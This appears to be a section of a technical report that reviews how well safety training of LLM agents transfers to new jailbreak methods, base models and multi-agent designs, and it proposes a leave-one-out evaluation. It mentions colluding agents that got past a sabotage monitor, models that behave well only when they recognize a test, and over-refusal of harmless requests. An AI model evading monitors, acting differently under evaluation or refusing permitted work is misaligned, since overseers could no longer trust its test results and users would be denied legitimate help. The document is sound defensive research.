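The evidence for transfer is strongest for new attacks. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues tested three Qwen models against attack methods not used in training. PAIR, which keeps rewriting a prompt until it works, succeeded 22% to 31% of the time before training and 11% to 19% afterward. AutoDAN, which searches for effective wording automatically, still succeeded against the 3-billion-parameter model 45% of the time, down from 52%. AgentSafeEvo and WaltzRL also did well on outside benchmarks. Training on IH-Challenge also made a model harder for paid human attackers to break.

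Self-RedTeam also provides the best evidence on new base models. Its recipe made most kinds of attack less successful on all five models, which came from two families. The side effects varied more. Llama's win rate on everyday instructions fell from 24.7% to 21.4%, while the Qwen models' win rates held steady or improved. Removing the private reasoning step reduced the share of harmless requests that the largest Qwen model answered from 96.9% to 94.8%, but Llama answered only about half without it. A developer who tuned the recipe on Qwen might have dropped that step as unnecessary.

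AgentSafeEvo's attacker became more effective against models outside the training game. There is no similar evidence that the defense training works on other models, because Wang and colleagues trained only one base model as a defender.

Evo-MARL comes closest to testing unfamiliar partners and designs. Pan and colleagues trained their agents in a chain but ran the HarmBench and JailBreakV tests in a hierarchy led by an image-and-text agent that was not part of the training. The attack success rate on HarmBench fell by 21 points for the smaller agents, and the other drops were between 5 and 8 points.

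These figures are limited evidence of transfer. HarmBench supplied at most 110 cases and JailBreakV at most 280, because the researchers counted only cases in which the attack had worked on the first agent. Even with those maximum sample sizes, only the 21-point drop would clearly exceed chance variation. The researchers also changed the partner and the system design together, so the experiment can't show which change the agents coped with. They compared the trained agents only with untrained ones, so ordinary safety training might have worked as well.

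AdvEvo-MARL covers three designs, but Pan and colleagues don't report which ones they used in training. Its results show how much designs can differ. The table gives the share of 3-billion-parameter agents that behaved unsafely at some point when one team member had a malicious personality.

| Design | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 36.1% | 35.6% |
| Tree | 41.3% | 35.0% |
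| Complete network | 54.7% | 3.7% |

The training appeared to have nearly solved the problem in the complete network but showed no benefit in the chain, so testing only one of these designs would have been misleading. The method did carry over to new kinds of tasks. Although the training tasks were all mathematics, the success rate of altered messages on coding tasks fell from 25.1% to 1.1% for the 7-billion-parameter agents in the complete network.

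In PROVE, a trained agent kept rejecting unverified work when paired with an untrained copy of the same model, but that partner was new only in lacking the training. WaltzRL's feedback agent learned to advise one conversation agent, and *The Alignment Waltz* leaves feedback agents that work with any model to future research. An ablation suggests that the fit between the two agents matters. The pair refused 22.4% of harmless OR-Bench requests when the conversation agent was frozen, compared with 9.9% when both agents trained. Some of this gap comes from the conversation agent's own improvement, so it doesn't measure how the feedback agent would perform with an unfamiliar model.

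### A leave-one-out test

A developer can test transfer to unfamiliar models and system designs in one experiment. It needs four model families, preferably from developers that don't train on one another's outputs, and three designs: a chain, a hierarchy and an open network in which any agent can message any other. That gives 12 combinations.

For each training run, the developer leaves out one model family and one system design and trains the ordering subagent on the remaining 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. The developer then tests the trained model on all 12 combinations.

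| Partner family | Design | Combinations | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 6 | Whether the training worked at all |
| New | Familiar | 2 | Transfer to partners |
| Familiar | New | 3 | Transfer to designs |
| New | New | 1 | Transfer to both together |

Twelve runs are enough for each combination to be the one that is new in both respects. Repeating each run with three random seeds produces 36 models. The developer also needs three copies that get only ordinary safety training, meaning refusals in chats with a user, and three trained on all 12 combinations, for a total of 42 models. All of them should start from the same base model and get the same amount of data, such as the 2,400 examples from the earlier data plan. Otherwise, a model could seem to transfer badly just because it was trained on fewer examples.

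The test uses 300 new scenarios, each with a harmful and a harmless version. Each model is tested on all 600 versions in each of 12 combinations, which makes 7,200 conversations per model and 302,400 in the whole experiment. If none of the 300 harmful requests succeeds in one combination, the failure rate there is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For 95% confidence across all 12 combinations at once, the bound rises to 1.8%.

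A smaller version uses four training runs with one seed each. The runs could leave out family A with the chain, B with the hierarchy, C with the network, and D with the chain. With one copy of each comparison model, this makes six models and 43,200 conversations. This version covers only 4 of the 12 new pairings and can't distinguish poor transfer from an unlucky training run.

For each combination, the developer can calculate how much of the training's benefit survives when the combination is new:

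$$T = \frac{F_{\text{ordinary}} - F_{\text{left out}}}{F_{\text{ordinary}} - F_{\text{all}}}$$

Suppose in one combination the model with ordinary safety training carries out 20% of harmful requests, the model trained on all 12 combinations carries out 2%, and the model trained without this family and design carries out 11%. Then T is 9/18, so half the benefit transferred. If the ordinary model fails no more often than the one trained on all 12, T has no useful meaning, and the developer didn't need agent training for that combination. The developer should make the same calculation for harmless tasks, since a model could refuse every unfamiliar partner and still get a high T.

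The results should include the worst combination as well as the average. If the failure rate is 1% in eleven combinations and 25% in the twelfth, the average is only 3%, but an attacker who can choose the partner and design will choose the twelfth. Summaries can easily omit such cases. For example, AdvEvo-MARL states in its text that the share of agents that behaved unsafely stayed below 35%, but its table includes a team at 50.4%.

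Chance will also make the worst result look somewhat worse than it is. If the true failure rate were 2% for every combination and the results were independent, the worst of the 12 would typically show about 3.3%. The developer should therefore rerun the worst combination with new scenarios before drawing conclusions.

To keep the comparison fair, the software should insert the harmful request itself and then let the partner continue freely, because some partner models would refuse to send the request or would tone it down. Each partner should also speak first in half of the conversations. ORBIT could run much of this, since it includes several system designs and lets researchers change the design by editing a configuration file.

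The scenarios should include several kinds of attack, some of them absent from training. Hagag and colleagues found that the monitor, which had stopped most sabotage of a coding project, gave no measurable protection against colluding agents. The monitor was a runtime defense, but a trained habit could be just as narrow. The developer can test transfer to a new base model by repeating the smaller version of the experiment on that model.

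### Results that mislead

A model family left out of training may still closely resemble the families included in it, for example if two companies trained their models on the outputs of the same larger model. Leaving out one of those families is a weak test of transfer to unfamiliar models. The developer can check for this resemblance by training a classifier to tell the families' messages apart. If the classifier can't distinguish the left-out family from the others, the developer should leave out a different family instead.

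Davidson and colleagues found that distilled models lost the most performance when they had to collaborate. With a small distilled partner, a harmful order might therefore also fail only because the two agents misunderstood each other. A low completion rate on the harmless versions of the orders would reveal this.

Test items from the same source as the training data can exaggerate the benefit of training. WaltzRL drew some of its training prompts from WildJailbreak and was tested on both WildJailbreak and FORTRESS, a separate source. Training the conversation agent alone reduced successful attacks by 66% on WildJailbreak and 44% on FORTRESS. The full two-agent system reduced them by 88% and 85%, so the feedback agent helped more on FORTRESS, where the prompts were less familiar.

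The experiment can give misleading results if the model recognizes the tests. All 12 combinations might share the same invented laboratory and style of system prompt, and the model could learn to behave well whenever it sees them. The developer should replay some real purchasing logs with the new partners and compare the failure rates with those in the tests. It also helps to check the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

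Finally, a model's partners can improve after it is released. Wang and colleagues tested the same original Qwen3-8B against attackers from different stages of training. The earliest attacker succeeded 55.8% of the time and the last 92.6%. A subagent that resists today's sales agents could give in to a more persuasive model next year.

### When to retest

Most changes affect only some of the 12 combinations, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the whole experiment each time.

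| Change | What to test again | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A partner's developer releases a new version | That family in all three designs | 1,800 |
| A customer connects the agents in a new way | All four families in the new design | 2,400 |
| The developer trains the subagent further | All 12 combinations | 7,200 |
| The developer switches to a new base model | The smaller experiment, including its training runs | 43,200 |

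Models need retesting after further training, even when that training is unrelated to safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* reports that a later round of helpfulness training removed about 16% of the safety gains. That loss is modest, but it is an average, and the tests did not include unfamiliar partners.

A company can also update a partner model without announcing it or changing the product name. The developer should therefore regularly ask each partner the same harmless questions and rerun the safety test for that model family when the answers change noticeably. When somebody finds an attack that works on the deployed subagent, the developer should run it in all 12 combinations before adding it to the training data, because once the model has trained on the attack, it can no longer be used to test how the model handles new ones.
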